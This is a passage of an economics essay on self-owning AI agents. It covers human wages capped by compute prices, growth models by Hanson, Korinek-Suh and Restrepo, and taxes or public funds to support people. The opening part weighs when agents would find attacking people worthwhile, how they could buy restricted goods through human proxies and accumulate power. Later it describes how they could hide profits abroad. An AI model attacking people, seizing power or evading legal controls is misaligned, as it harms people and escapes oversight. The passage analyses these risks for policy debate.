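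Property can raise p as well as R. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on personhood, but mentions the worry that personhood would let AI systems lawfully accumulate resources and concentrate power. In the example, if wealth raised the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 30%, attacking would be worth $300 million, and the peace would no longer hold. The law could limit what agents may buy, as it limits people's purchases of explosives, but an agent with money could pay someone else to buy restricted goods for it.

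People also have to keep offering something that agents want. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because her time has better uses. The principle guarantees some gain from trade, but the gain may be tiny. If an hour of human work saves an agent $2 of compute, the land under the worker's house could easily be worth more to the agent than her labour. R could then shrink while p rises.

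Finally, the agents have to believe that people will keep the bargain. A legislature that grants property rights can also repeal them, and the state bans suggest that voters might approve. Repeal would be less likely if the rights brought people steady income, for instance through taxes on the agents' profits.

Barnett's moral argument doesn't depend on any of this. He thinks whether a mind runs on cells or chips is irrelevant to whether it deserves freedom, and that we would be appalled by parents who engineered a child purely to serve them. The comparison works only if AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which experts dispute. Barnett is also willing to accept people peacefully losing most of their relative influence. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom prospered by investing in industry even as their class declined.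 But the aristocrats had land to rent out or sell, while most people today own little apart from their ability to work.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose an agent can do everything a bookkeeper does, customers don't care which of them does it, and the agent needs $2 of compute for each hour of her work. A firm that pays her $25 an hour could save $23 by switching. She can keep the job only if she accepts $2 or less. Economists call the agent a perfect substitute, and it sets a ceiling on her wage:

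highest wage = compute needed to replace an hour of work × price of compute

The ceiling is the same whether or not the agent has an owner. If the firm also had to spend $3 an hour supervising the agent, she could charge up to $5. A model that needed half the compute would lower the ceiling even if the price of compute stayed the same.

The bookkeeper can earn more than the ceiling by moving to a job that agents can't do. If there were no such jobs, she would earn at most $80 for a 40-hour week. Automation would make many goods cheaper, but it would not create more land where people want to live, so her rent might still be more than she earned.

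Now suppose compute becomes scarce because chip factories can't keep up with demand. A drug company offers $20 for the compute that could replace an hour of bookkeeping, because it can earn more by using that compute to search for medicines. Once the price reaches $20, the bookkeeper can charge up to that much for an hour's work. She could find work even if the agent were better at her job, since the compute is more valuable elsewhere. Her wage could still be below $20 if many people were looking for the same work, even with no agents doing it.

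High prices also encourage companies to build more chips and power stations, so the ceiling may come back down. Three economic models of this process differ on how far it falls.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson assumed that computers keep getting cheaper and gradually take over more jobs. While they do only a few jobs, they make workers more productive, so wages rise. Once they can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halved every two years, a $2 ceiling on wages would fall to about 6 cents after ten years. The economy in Hanson's model grows much faster than ours, so people who own part of it could still become rich.

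In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first, and leave open whether machines ever reach every job. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if there is a hardest task and machines master it. Wages can also fall before machines can do every task, when automation outpaces investment and displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. A fixed supply of resources such as land can make the fall worse, because each additional machine or worker then adds less output.

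Wages hold up better in Pascual Restrepo's model, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Compute can eventually do all valuable work, and the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some of the less essential ones. Their wages settle at the value of the compute that could replace them, which doesn't collapse because additional compute stays as productive as before. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero as compute grows. If all human work is equivalent to one unit of compute and the economy has one unit, labour earns half of the combined income. With 99 units, labour earns 1%, although an hour's pay buys as much as it did before.

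All three models have the ceiling, so their disagreement is about how much an extra unit of compute is worth when compute is already abundant. Restrepo's answer holds only if energy, land and raw materials don't become bottlenecks. That may be true for a decade or two of building data centres, but it is harder to believe of an economy that keeps multiplying in size on one planet.

### What people could live on

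People would still earn more than the ceiling in work that customers want a person to do. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. Some people may also prefer a human nurse, priest or judge, however well an agent performs.

This work depends on other people having money. Suppose people receive $100 in total from property and the state, and spend a fifth of everything they receive on one another's work. Their earnings, E, are then

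E = 0.2 × (100 + E), so E = 25

If the $100 fell to $50, earnings would fall to $12.50, and if it fell to zero, earnings would too. Human services can circulate this income and add to it, but they can't replace it. Self-owning agents would reduce these earnings by keeping profits that a human owner might have spent on a nurse or a concert. They could offset this only by hiring people themselves. They have no obvious use for a priest, but they might pay people for warehouse work or for a signature that satisfies an identity check.

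Owning capital is a better protection, but many people have little or none. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households hold about two-thirds of household wealth, and the poorer half around 2.5%. If everyone lived on capital and income were distributed like this, the poorer half would share about $2.50 of every $100.

Giving each person an agent might not help much, because competition would erode the agent's profit. The lasting income would go to owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as chips, electricity or land. Sam Altman has suggested instead giving everyone a share of computing capacity, which they could use or sell. That share would be worth a lot while compute was scarce, but it would steadily lose value in Hanson's scenario, where the price of compute keeps falling.

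Self-owning agents would compete with people for these assets, and could reinvest everything they earned. Their bids would push up land prices and rents, which would benefit landowners at tenants' expense. If the law barred agents from holding land or shares, they would need human nominees or the kind of company Bayern describes, which would slow them down.

People without property would depend on taxes and transfers. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, around a tenth of US output in 2025. If output tripled, the same payment would take less than 4% of it. But the money would have to come from a new source, because American governments now raise much of their revenue from wages. A tax on compute would bring in money and raise the wage ceiling. If the tax were $1 for every $2 of compute, our bookkeeper could charge $3. But everything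 agents make would cost more, and some companies would move their computing abroad.

A government could instead own part of the economy. Alaska invests some of its oil revenue in a state-owned fund, and over the past decade it has usually paid each resident between $1,000 and $1,700 a year. A fund that held shares in data centres could pay out much more as they grew, and it would bring in income without a new tax. It would earn money from agents that own themselves only through what they paid for compute.

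Legal personhood might make self-owning agents easier to tax, because an agent that had it could have a tax number and a bank account that the authorities can seize. An unregistered agent could keep its money in a wallet and send its profits to a copy in another country, much as multinational companies shift profits between subsidiaries. Taxes on land and on the electricity used by data centres would avoid this problem, because they apply no matter who owns the agents. But a government that relied on these taxes would have a reason to welcome more agents, including ones that outbid its own citizens for land and electricity.
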